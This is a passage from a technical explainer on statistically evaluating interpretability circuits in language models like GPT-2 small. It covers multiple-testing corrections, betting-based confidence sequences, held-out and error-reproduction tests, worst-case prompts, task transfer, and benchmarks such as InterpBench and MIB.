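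### Testing many edges or circuits

Each test at a significance level of 0.05 has up to a 5% chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis. With independent tests on 100 edges, the chance of at least one false rejection can be as high as 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Almost any large circuit whose edges are all exactly at the threshold would therefore fail a minimality test that has no correction for multiple testing.

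The Bonferroni correction, which Shi and colleagues use, divides the significance level by the number of tests m:

corrected level = α / m

For 100 edges, the corrected level is 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005. The chance of at least one false rejection is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

In the minimality test, this correction makes a circuit more likely to pass. With 1,000 random edges and no correction, the test labels an edge unnecessary if its effect is larger than those of 883 random edges or fewer. With the correction for 100 edges, the cutoff falls to about 867. An edge with a larger effect than 875 random edges is therefore labelled unnecessary without the correction but not with it. So the more edges a circuit has, the harder it is to show that any particular one is unnecessary.

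Researchers who run many tests can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ k · α / m

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then rejects the null hypotheses for the k smallest p-values. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.2 and 0.6. Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 0.01, so it rejects one null hypothesis. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the p-values with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 and rejects three.

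*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applies this procedure to its tests of how circuits function. Of 160 tests, 38 were significant, including all six that involved random baselines but none of the 20 on circuit quality. Reporting only the 38 would hide the 122 that were not significant.

### An error bar that survives early stopping

Random circuits provide a baseline, but the candidate's score is an average over a limited sample of prompts. Miller and colleagues found that scores for IOI can vary widely between prompts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a way to calculate error bars for interventional scores.

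The researcher must first specify what the score is an average of. She names an input distribution D, such as IOI sentences from 15 templates with random names, and an intervention distribution Π, which determines what she replaces and with what. The quantity she wants to know is

θ = average of Y(x, i) over inputs x from D and interventions i from Π

where Y is a score between 0 and 1. For a circuit whose clean activations she restores in a corrupted run, Y is the recovery, which is the normalised faithfulness limited to between 0 and 1. If she always restores the same circuit in the same way, Π contains only that intervention.

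The choice of Π can determine the result. Asiaee simplified a small image classifier by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then swapped the values of random units between inputs to test whether the simplified network still agreed with the original. For the best method, agreement was 99.0% when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 68.9% when the chance was 50%. A claim that the simplification is "99% faithful" therefore needs to include the swap probability.

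For a sample size n fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval around the sample mean with a half-width of

√( log(2/δ) / (2n) )

where δ is the allowed chance of error. With 2,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.030. The guarantee no longer holds if the researcher checks the interval after every 100 prompts and stops as soon as it lies above her target. Each check is another opportunity for a lucky sample to produce a favourable result, and the 5% limit covers only a single check.

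A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a probability of at least 1 − δ that all of them contain θ. She can then look as often as she likes and stop whenever she likes. The simplest way to construct one is to divide the allowed error among all sample sizes, using

δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²)

in place of δ at sample size n. These values add up to δ over all n. With 2,000 prompts, the half-width grows from 0.030 to 0.070, which is the price of being allowed to look early.

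Asiaee gets much narrower intervals from a method based on betting. For each possible value m of the true mean, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the scores will differ from m. After each score Y, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(Y − m)

where λ is a bet chosen before seeing Y. If m is the true mean, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The researcher can therefore rule out any m for which it reaches 20, if δ is 0.05. Suppose every prompt scores 0.97 and λ is 0.5. The bet against m = 0.90 multiplies the money by 1.035 each time, so it passes 20 after 88 prompts. The method is efficient when scores vary little, because the gambler then wins steadily.

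Asiaee also tested the guarantee by checking the interval after every 10 samples and stopping as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of 500 such runs.

### What the error bars show for IOI

Asiaee evaluated five IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small by restoring their clean activations in corrupted runs. With 2,000 samples, the half-width was about 0.070 for the simple intervals and 0.005 for the betting intervals. The table shows how many samples the betting method needed to certify that the true mean was at least 0.90 or 0.95.

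| Heads | Mean recovery | Samples for 0.90 | Samples for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

The simple method needed 1,875 samples to certify 0.90 for the 13-head circuit, and couldn't certify 0.95 for any of the five within 2,000.

The 3-head circuit, which consists of name movers, recovers nearly as much as the 13-head one. The result is precise, but it provides little evidence about the other ten heads. Restoring the clean output of the Name Mover Heads puts the answer directly into the residual stream, so the heads that normally determine where they attend are no longer needed. Limiting each score to 1 also hides overshooting, since a circuit that recovers 150% on a prompt scores the same as one that recovers 100%. The certificates compare each circuit with a fixed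 threshold, so they don't show how well a random set of heads would do.

The intervals for the 3-head and 13-head circuits overlap slightly. To test whether the larger circuit is really better, a researcher should run both on the same prompts and calculate an interval for the difference in their scores, which usually varies less than the separate scores. If she tests all five circuits and reports only the best, she should also correct for that choice, for example by using δ = 0.01 for each.

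Asiaee's method also lets her concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose failures. If she draws one type of intervention five times as often as under Π, she gives each of those results a weight of one fifth, so the average still estimates θ. In the experiments with the image classifier, this targeting didn't save samples overall. Showing that a poor simplification had less than 70% agreement took a median of 88 samples with ordinary random sampling and 118 with the better of two targeted methods. Certifying a good one took 1,217 samples with ordinary sampling and 1,708 and 3,800 with the targeted methods.

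These intervals, like Shi and colleagues' tests, treat the circuit as fixed. But the search that found it also used a sample of prompts, and a different sample might have led to a different circuit. Even a narrow interval around the circuit's faithfulness score doesn't include this variation. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the circuit itself as an estimate. They created 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and ran the whole search again on each. The resulting circuits often differed substantially, so the researchers recommend reporting this variation alongside the faithfulness score.

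## Checking the circuit on new prompts and on the model's mistakes

Even a circuit that beats random subgraphs and has a narrow error bar may score well only because of the prompts used to find it. A search keeps whatever does well on those prompts, including components that look important by chance. Suppose a researcher compares 100 circuits whose true faithfulness is 0.80, and each measured score has an independent sampling error with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the best of the 100 scores will be about 0.93, but the circuit with that score will score about 0.80 on new prompts.

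### Separate prompts for finding, choosing and testing

To avoid this, the researcher can divide her prompts into three sets. She runs the search on the discovery set and uses the validation set to choose the circuit's size and other settings. She then scores the final circuit once on the test set. If she changes a setting after seeing the test score, she needs new test prompts.

Zhang and colleagues used 13,000 IOI prompts for discovery, 10,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. They also kept separate the prompts that supplied replacement values. For EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, they chose the smallest circuit they tried that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 on the validation set.

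Dividing prompts at random may not be enough when they all come from a few templates, because the same two names can appear in nearly identical sentences in different sets. In a later search, Zhang and colleagues therefore made sure that no pair of names appeared in both the discovery and validation prompts.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* kept only prompt pairs on which the model succeeded. It used 500 pairs with a large logit difference to find the circuits and tested the circuits on the rest. This separates discovery from testing, but it leaves out the model's mistakes, so a circuit's score would not drop if it failed to reproduce them.

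### New prompts with the old ablation

New prompts don't help if the problem is the ablation method. A search under mean ablation drops edges that can be replaced with their means with little effect on performance. Testing the circuit with the same means largely repeats that check, and any information the means leak during the search also leaks during the test.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an example in the published IOI circuit. They inserted "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to" so that both names appeared twice. An algorithm that strikes out repeated names should have no answer left. They also tried prompts with two extra mentions of "Mary".

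| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| One extra "Mary" | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Two extra "Mary"s | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The extra mentions make the task harder for the model, but the circuit still gets nearly every answer right because it includes the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads only at the second "John". The test replaces their outputs at every other position with mean values, so the S-Inhibition Heads can receive the signal that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is. They then always steer the Name Mover Heads away from "John". In the full model, S-Inhibition Head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John".

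The list of positions and the ablation therefore reveal which name is wrong. This goes unnoticed on ordinary IOI prompts because they repeat only one name. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the longer prompts, they found all the original heads again, plus some edges from the extra tokens. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That seems fair for the choice of heads, but the circuit with its original positions doesn't match the model on these prompts.

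Testing a circuit with a second kind of ablation can also show whether its faithfulness depends on the procedure. Zhang and colleagues used resampling to choose the size of their Edge Pruning circuits for IOI. On the test set, these circuits had a faithfulness of 1.00 under resampling but 1.49 under mean ablation.

### Circuits that correct the model

To see whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes, Zhang and colleagues measured agreement separately on prompts the model answered correctly and prompts it got wrong. For IOI, they compared only the logits of the two names, and GPT-2 small gave the wrong name the higher logit on 884 of the 100,000 test prompts.

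Under mean ablation, the four circuits tested matched 97.3–99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors.

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness, mean ablation | Errors reproduced, mean ablation | Errors reproduced, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual (Wang and colleagues) | 26 heads | 0.956 | 15.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 41.7% | 51.4% |
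| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 11.4% | 17.6% |

The manual circuit reproduces 15.2% of the model's errors and gives the right name on the other 84.8%. Guessing between the two names would reproduce half of the errors. Under resampling, the manual circuit reproduces more of them, but its agreement with the model on correct answers drops to 91.2%.

Because errors are so rare, overall agreement barely reflects how well the circuit reproduces them. The manual circuit matches the model on 99.5% of the 99,116 correct answers but only 15.2% of the 884 errors, for an overall agreement of about 98.8%. That figure would be 99.5% if the circuit reproduced every error and 98.6% if it reproduced none.

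ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning all searched for circuits that matched the model's output distribution, whether or not its answer was right, so none of them rewarded a circuit for correcting the model. But only 135 of the 13,000 prompts in the discovery set were errors, so a circuit could fail to reproduce them with little effect on the overall match. Giving errors half of the total weight in a separate ACDC search raised agreement with the model on its errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

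But rarity can't be the whole explanation. Gemma-2 2B got 38.4% of the discovery questions wrong on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges still matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers but only 54.4% of its errors.

Not every circuit reproduces the model's correct answers more often than its errors. On the Python documentation task, one EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers under mean ablation. The gap can also be small because the circuit reproduces correct answers poorly. For the manual documentation circuit, switching from mean ablation to resampling narrowed the gap from 41.3 to 8.2 percentage points, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

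### Restoring the missing errors

If the manual IOI circuit fails to reproduce the model's errors because it lacks components, adding the right ones should fix this. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 combinations of a head and a token position outside the circuit for additions that would reproduce more errors without losing many correct answers. They added 63, then tested the expanded circuit without further changes on another 26,000 prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong.

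| Circuit | Errors reproduced | Correct answers matched |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.2% | 99.3% |
| With the 63 additions | 75.1% | 98.9% |
| With random additions of similar structure | 17.3–41.3% (median 29.3%) | – |
| Original, with a constant added to the wrong name's logit | 20.4% | 98.9% |

The controls test whether the 63 additions reproduce more errors simply because they enlarge the circuit or bias it towards the wrong name. Random additions also tended to reproduce more errors, but far fewer than the chosen ones did. To test for bias, Zhang and colleagues added a constant that made the original circuit favour the wrong name slightly on every prompt. They set the constant so that the circuit lost about as many correct answers as it does with the 63 additions, and it recovered only a few errors. So the chosen additions contain information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

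Zhang and colleagues then traced how the added heads work on the 137 newly reproduced errors. In one example, Courtney gives a bone to Sara, but the model answers "Courtney". Some of the added heads carry information about the object, which has no role in the usual account of the IOI circuit. This information changes the signal from the S-Inhibition Heads and leads the Name Mover Heads to copy the wrong name. Replacing it with the information for "snack" restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. Holding the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs fixed eliminated 68 of those corrections.

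The repair enlarges the circuit from 26 combinations of head and position to 89. The repaired circuit also lost more correct answers than the original on another 5,200 prompts, where agreement fell by 0.85 percentage points instead of 0.41. Under resampling, it reproduced 60.9% of the model's errors, compared with 40.9% for the original.

Reproducing the model's errors doesn't prove that a circuit has the right mechanism either. For Qwen-2.5 0.5B on ARC-Challenge, adding a fitted constant to each answer option's logit raised a circuit's error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% without changing the circuit. A researcher should therefore compare any repair to a circuit with a simple correction to its output.

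The test also works only if the model makes enough errors. Zhang and colleagues left out the greater-than task because GPT-2 small reportedly makes no errors on it, and they left out an addition task because the test set contained only seven model errors.

### Are mistakes just close calls?

A defender of these circuits could reply that a model's mistakes tend to have small logit differences. If the logit for the wrong answer, "John", is only 0.3 higher than the logit for the correct one, a small inaccuracy in the circuit is enough to change the answer. The same inaccuracy would not change a correct answer with a logit difference of 3.5.

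To test this, Zhang and colleagues tried to pair each IOI error with a correct answer that the model gave by the same margin, to within 0.1 logits. They found matches for 805 of the 884 errors.

| Circuit, mean ablation | Gap on all prompts (percentage points) | Gap after matching (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 84.3 | 80.1 |
| ACDC | 85.5 | 79.8 |
| EAP-IG | 57.4 | 39.5 |
| Edge Pruning | 86.9 | 81.9 |

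For three of the four circuits, close calls explain very little of the gap. These circuits may capture the usual preference for the right name but miss what is unusual about particular prompts. Such a circuit would pull every logit difference towards the average, so narrowly correct answers would stay correct and narrow errors would become correct.

The reply works better for multiple-choice questions. For Llama-3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, a circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. But it reproduced only 46.7% of the correct answers that were as close as the errors, so in that case it did no worse on errors than on equally close correct answers. On the easier ARC questions, though, gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points remained for Gemma's circuits at several sizes.

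### The worst prompts

A circuit can also fail on prompts that the model answers correctly, and an average hides those failures too. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for them by calculating the KL divergence between the circuit's and the model's outputs on a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts for each of three tasks. The table gives their results for pairs matched as in the original datasets.

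| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The IOI prompts on which the circuit does worst look ordinary. In one, Jacob gives a necklace after he and Stephen have had fun at the house. The model continues with "Stephen", but the circuit scores "Jacob" much higher. The circuit did especially badly on prompts about a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits Zhang and colleagues' later finding that information about the object can affect the choice of name.

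When they allowed any clean prompt to be paired with any corrupted one, the mean divergence for IOI rose to 5.15. They defend this harsher test by arguing that the claimed algorithm doesn't depend on the place or the object. The greater-than circuit did best again. Its worst cases came from pairing a late year such as 1694, which allows few continuations, with a corrupted year ending in 01, which allows almost any. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit's top answer matched the model's.

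The worst prompt in a sample may not be the worst one possible, but a researcher can put a bound on how common bad prompts are. If she draws n prompts independently, the probability that at least one scores above the true 99th percentile is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 299 prompts, she can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of prompts from the same source have a larger divergence than the worst one she saw. A single extreme prompt can make this bound very loose, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso use a slightly lower value from a larger sample. With 1,049 prompts, the sixth-largest divergence is an upper bound on the 99th percentile with about 95% confidence. Neither bound covers prompts from a different source.

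More recent work replaces sampling with proof. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits C that satisfy

‖ circuit(z) − model(z) ‖ ≤ δ for every input z in a chosen region

Hadad and colleagues check a circuit over a whole region of inputs, such as every image that differs from a given one by less than a set amount. They join the circuit and the full network into one network with a shared input, then use verification software to check that the two outputs stay within a set bound of each other. A similar check covers a continuous range of replacement values. The guarantee holds for every input in the region, but a region around known images doesn't include new kinds of input, and they tested the method only on vision models.

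### Other versions of the same task

All the IOI prompts in Zhang and colleagues' test set come from the same templates as the discovery prompts. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) varied the task instead. They created 32 versions of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two, passive sentences instead of active ones, or single letters instead of names. For each version, they found circuits with EAP-IG on 600 prompts and tested them on 200 others.

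They then tested each circuit on related versions of its task. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse on the related version than the circuit found on that version, by more than sampling noise could explain. They ran this test in both directions on 136 pairs of task versions across three language models.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
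|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

A circuit's faithfulness can fall sharply on new kinds of prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on prompts about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Testing it only on held-out prompts about the first object would not have revealed this drop.

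The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the best evidence that the model handles two versions of a task differently. The 86 pairs in which only one circuit transfers are harder to interpret, because one circuit may contain everything the other needs plus extra parts, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap.

Mixing all the versions in the discovery set can produce a circuit that combines several mechanisms. To show this, Rai and colleagues mixed addition with the box task in Llama-3.1-8B.

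| Discovery prompts | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on the box task |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box task only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does well on both tasks, even though each single-task circuit barely works on the other task. It is useful for locating components, but describing it as one algorithm would be a mistake. Researchers should therefore report a separate score for each version of the task, even if they found the circuit on a mixture of them.

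Circuits with different structures may still work the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* searched for copying circuits using tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common. The edges differed, but circuits found in one band also worked in the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance. The same tests detected a difference in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules. Comparing edges would have suggested specialised mechanisms in both experiments, so testing whether circuits transfer is more informative.

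Which versions of the prompt are worth testing depends on the model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate IOI circuit for every prompt that the model answers correctly. These circuits group mainly by whether the subject or the indirect object comes first in GPT-2 small, and by the wording of the sentence in Pythia. A test with only one name order could therefore miss much of the variation in GPT-2 small's circuits, even if it used thousands of names.

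### Ablation on unfamiliar data

Removal tests can also give different results on new data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers on strings of parentheses that two rules classify in the same way. One rule checks only that there are equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also checks that they are properly nested. The researchers then tested the transformers on strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers but aren't properly nested.

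Li and colleagues ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, while accuracy on unfamiliar strings often changed substantially. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was 0.24, so the effect on familiar strings poorly predicted the effect on unfamiliar ones. They suggest that backup mechanisms compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones, which would be a form of self-repair that depends on the input.

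The correlation may be low partly because of the choice of score. If accuracy on familiar strings hardly changes in any model, there is little variation for the other effect to correlate with. A continuous score might have shown a closer relationship. The models are also tiny, and the ablation changed all heads at once instead of testing a particular circuit.

Still, some results are hard to attribute to the score. Certain heads attend to where the nesting goes wrong, or everywhere else, depending on how the string ends. Models with these heads were more likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings, yet ablating attention in such models made them follow the rule more closely. The heads' presence therefore helped predict that a model would follow the rule, even though their attention patterns worked against it.

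Some mechanisms may affect only unfamiliar inputs. Eighteen of the one-layer models classified unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone. They classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, which isn't possible using only the first symbol. A removal test on familiar strings could therefore miss the components that produce the first-symbol shortcut. If a circuit is meant to explain a model's behavior on new kinds of input, researchers need to repeat the removal test on those inputs before they dismiss a component as irrelevant.

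## Whether a high score picks out the right circuit

A researcher who keeps the circuit with the highest faithfulness assumes that better circuits get higher scores. She can't check this on GPT-2 small, because nobody knows its true circuit. Researchers usually compare against the published IOI circuit, but it failed Wang and colleagues' own completeness test.

To check the score, a researcher needs a network whose mechanism she already knows. Compiled networks such as the one for X-Proportion qualify, but they barely resemble trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each feature has its own direction, whereas trained networks are thought to pack many features into overlapping directions. A method that works on a compiled network may therefore fail on a trained one.

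### Networks trained to contain a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to implement circuits they had chosen beforehand. Eighty-five implement programs compiled with Tracr. The other implements a simplified IOI circuit with three steps: find the repeated name, pass it on, and raise the logits of all other names.

Their method builds on interchange intervention training, which turns the interchange test into a training objective. They assign each step of the program to a component of the new network, such as an attention head. During training, they take a step's value from the run on one input and insert it into the run on another, in both the program and the network, and penalise the network if its output differs from the program's.

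This leaves a loophole, because the swaps never touch components without an assigned step. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the network adds up three units:

A = 3x + 2, B = x, C = −x

In the proposed circuit, only A has an assigned step. B and C cancel each other out in every ordinary run and whenever A is swapped, so the network passes the test. But copying B's value from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 5 to 9, although B is supposedly outside the circuit.

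Gupta and colleagues therefore add a third term to the training loss:

loss = error in ordinary runs + error after swapping an assigned component + w × error after swapping an unassigned component

The weight w was between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the required output every time on the validation data. Some components outside the circuit strongly affected the output without the third term, but these components had little effect under resampling or mean ablation once the term was included.

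Under zero ablation, however, components outside the circuit did affect the output. The third term allows this because if a component adds the same constant on every input, swapping in its value from another input changes nothing, while zero ablation removes the constant. The known circuit therefore correctly describes how the network responds to different inputs, but it may leave out constants that the network needs.

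The weights of these networks are distributed much like those of ordinarily trained ones. Gupta and colleagues also ablated the components that ACDC rejected at various thresholds. The effect on accuracy in these networks was closer to the effect in ordinarily trained networks than the effect in compiled networks was.

Because the correct circuits were known, search methods could be graded by AUROC, which here is the probability that a method ranks a random edge in the circuit above a random edge outside it. Across the 16 networks, ACDC did significantly better than Subnetwork Probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits found by hand, had not shown which of the two was better. EAP did poorly, while EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

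Each network is very small and performs one task, whereas a language model uses the same components for many. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. This would handicap methods that rely on gradients, such as EAP, which could do better on an ordinary model. A method that fails on the collection might therefore still find accurate circuits in advanced language models, although Gupta and colleagues describe the collection as a worst-case analysis and conclude that it won't.

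### A common benchmark for trained models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared search methods in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, using ordinary language models whose true circuits are unknown: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. They also included a network trained to implement a known IOI circuit, as in InterpBench. The four tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose prompt contains the answer, and the ARC science questions. Each prompt has a fixed corrupted partner, so the ablation is the same for every method. For IOI, a private test set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

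If f(C_k) is the normalised faithfulness of a circuit with a share k of the model's edges, the benchmark's two circuit scores are

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and join the points with straight lines. To compare circuits made of nodes with circuits made of edges, they count a node as all of its outgoing edges.

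Because k is on a linear scale, large circuits dominate both scores. If one method's circuits jump from a faithfulness of 0 to 1 at 1% of the edges, and another's do so at 5%, their CMDs would be about 0.01 and 0.03. This fivefold difference in size matters a great deal to someone trying to understand the circuit, but it hardly changes the score. For comparison, a method that recovers nothing with up to half of the edges would score 0.75, roughly what random circuits got.

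The table gives some of the results. A lower CMD is better. The last column is the AUROC on the network with the known circuit, where higher is better.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small (CMD) | IOI, Qwen (CMD) | Multiple choice, Qwen (CMD) | ARC-Challenge, Llama (CMD) | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | 0.28 |
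| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling learns which edges to keep. The information flow routes method involves no intervention and keeps an edge if one component's output resembles the next component's input.

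The version of EAP-IG that blends inputs did best on average on both CPR and CMD. Circuits made of whole nodes did worse because each node adds many edges.

A method's CMD didn't reliably indicate how well it recovered the known circuit. Information flow routes matched the leading method's AUROC of 0.71, yet its CMD was sometimes no better than that of random circuits. Patching each edge separately had the best CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small but ranked the known circuit's edges worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues note that they ran this slow method on fewer examples, and that it tests each edge with all the others intact.

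The ablation used in the search also affected CMD much more than AUROC. When EAP used mean ablation instead of matched prompts, its CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small worsened from 0.03 to 0.29, while its AUROC on the known circuit rose from 0.73 to 0.78. Mueller and colleagues expected the worse CMD because the benchmark tests circuits with matched prompts. Part of a good CMD score may therefore come from searching and testing with the same ablation.

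This comparison is only suggestive, because the AUROC comes from one small network and the CMDs come from other networks. Random scores should have an AUROC of about 0.5, not 0.44, so AUROC differences of a few hundredths probably mean little.

### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

A more direct test is to score two circuits of the same size in the same network, one of which is known to be better by a separate measure. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for 14 reference circuits. Four are published circuits for IOI, greater-than, Python documentation and predicting the letters of an acronym. The other ten come from InterpBench.

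They first made alternative circuits using hand-set rules instead of search methods. For each reference circuit, they removed some edges at random and added the same number from outside it, replacing anywhere from one edge to 75% of the circuit. For the acronyms task, they swapped whole heads instead. This gave 120 to 180 distinct alternatives per task, depending on the circuit's size.

Each circuit then got two scores on separate sets of 100 prompts. The first was faithfulness, measured by KL divergence under resampling, mean or zero ablation. The second was held-out agreement, which is how often the circuit's top answer matched the full model's, even when the model was wrong. Held-out agreement always used resampling, with three replacement prompts per test prompt. For the greater-than task, it was instead how often the circuit's answer was a valid later year.

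A reversal is a pair in which the circuit with better faithfulness has worse held-out agreement. The table gives the percentage of reversals among pairs of alternatives. Choosing at random would reverse half of the pairs that aren't tied.

| Circuit | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
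| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Ten InterpBench circuits | 0.7–16.3% | 1.1–21.6% | 8.4–70.2% |

On the greater-than task, faithfulness under zero ablation was no better than chance at identifying the better circuit. When the worse circuit scored higher, it was worse by 25.5 percentage points on average. Such reversals were rarer under resampling and usually small. For the four published circuits, the median loss was 1 point, although 333 of the 2,879 reversals had losses of at least 5 points.

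The most extreme reversals involve the known circuits. In one InterpBench network, the known circuit matched the model on 99.9% of answers, while 30 alternatives with three quarters of its edges replaced matched on only about 11% on average. Under zero ablation, however, all 30 alternatives had better faithfulness than the known circuit.

This result may be due more to zero ablation than to a problem with faithfulness in general. InterpBench's training allows components outside the circuit to supply constants. Zero ablation removes those constants, so the known circuit may not be the right answer under that test. Under resampling, which resembles the swaps used in training, no alternative that was worse by 5 points or more had better faithfulness than its reference circuit in any of the 14 tasks.

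### Reversals among the results of real searches

Random edits produce many circuits that no search would return, so Geng and colleagues ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and an edge version of Subnetwork Probing 30 times each on every task. They cut each result to the size of the reference circuit and compared pairs of circuits only within the same method and task. For the four tasks with published circuits, the worse circuit had better faithfulness under resampling in the following share of pairs.

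| Search method | Reversals | Average loss in held-out agreement |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Subnetwork Probing on edges | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

So a researcher who uses faithfulness to choose between two circuits from one of these methods would pick the one with lower agreement about 13–24% of the time. The loss in agreement is often small. The median was 0.67 points, and only 36 of the 959 reversals lowered agreement by 5 points or more. On tasks that ask for one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300, since there are 100 prompts with three replacements each.

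Differences this small could easily change with another sample of prompts, and Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference when they counted reversals. Small differences may also explain why the reversal rate was highest for EAP-IG, whose circuits averaged 98.1% agreement on IOI and 99.7% on greater-than, leaving little room for their scores to differ. A high reversal rate can therefore occur even when a method consistently finds good circuits.

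KL divergence and agreement can also rank circuits differently, even when both are correct. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 52% and "John" 48%, and two circuits give the following probabilities.

| Circuit | "Mary" | "John" | KL from full model | Same top answer as the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 51% | 0.002 | No |
| 2 | 90% | 10% | 0.47 | Yes |

Circuit 1 almost exactly reproduces the model's nearly even split between the two answers, but slightly favors the one the model doesn't. Circuit 2 favors the same answer as the model, but with far too much confidence. It would be unfair to count this pair as an error for KL divergence, since circuit 1 is arguably the better account of the model.

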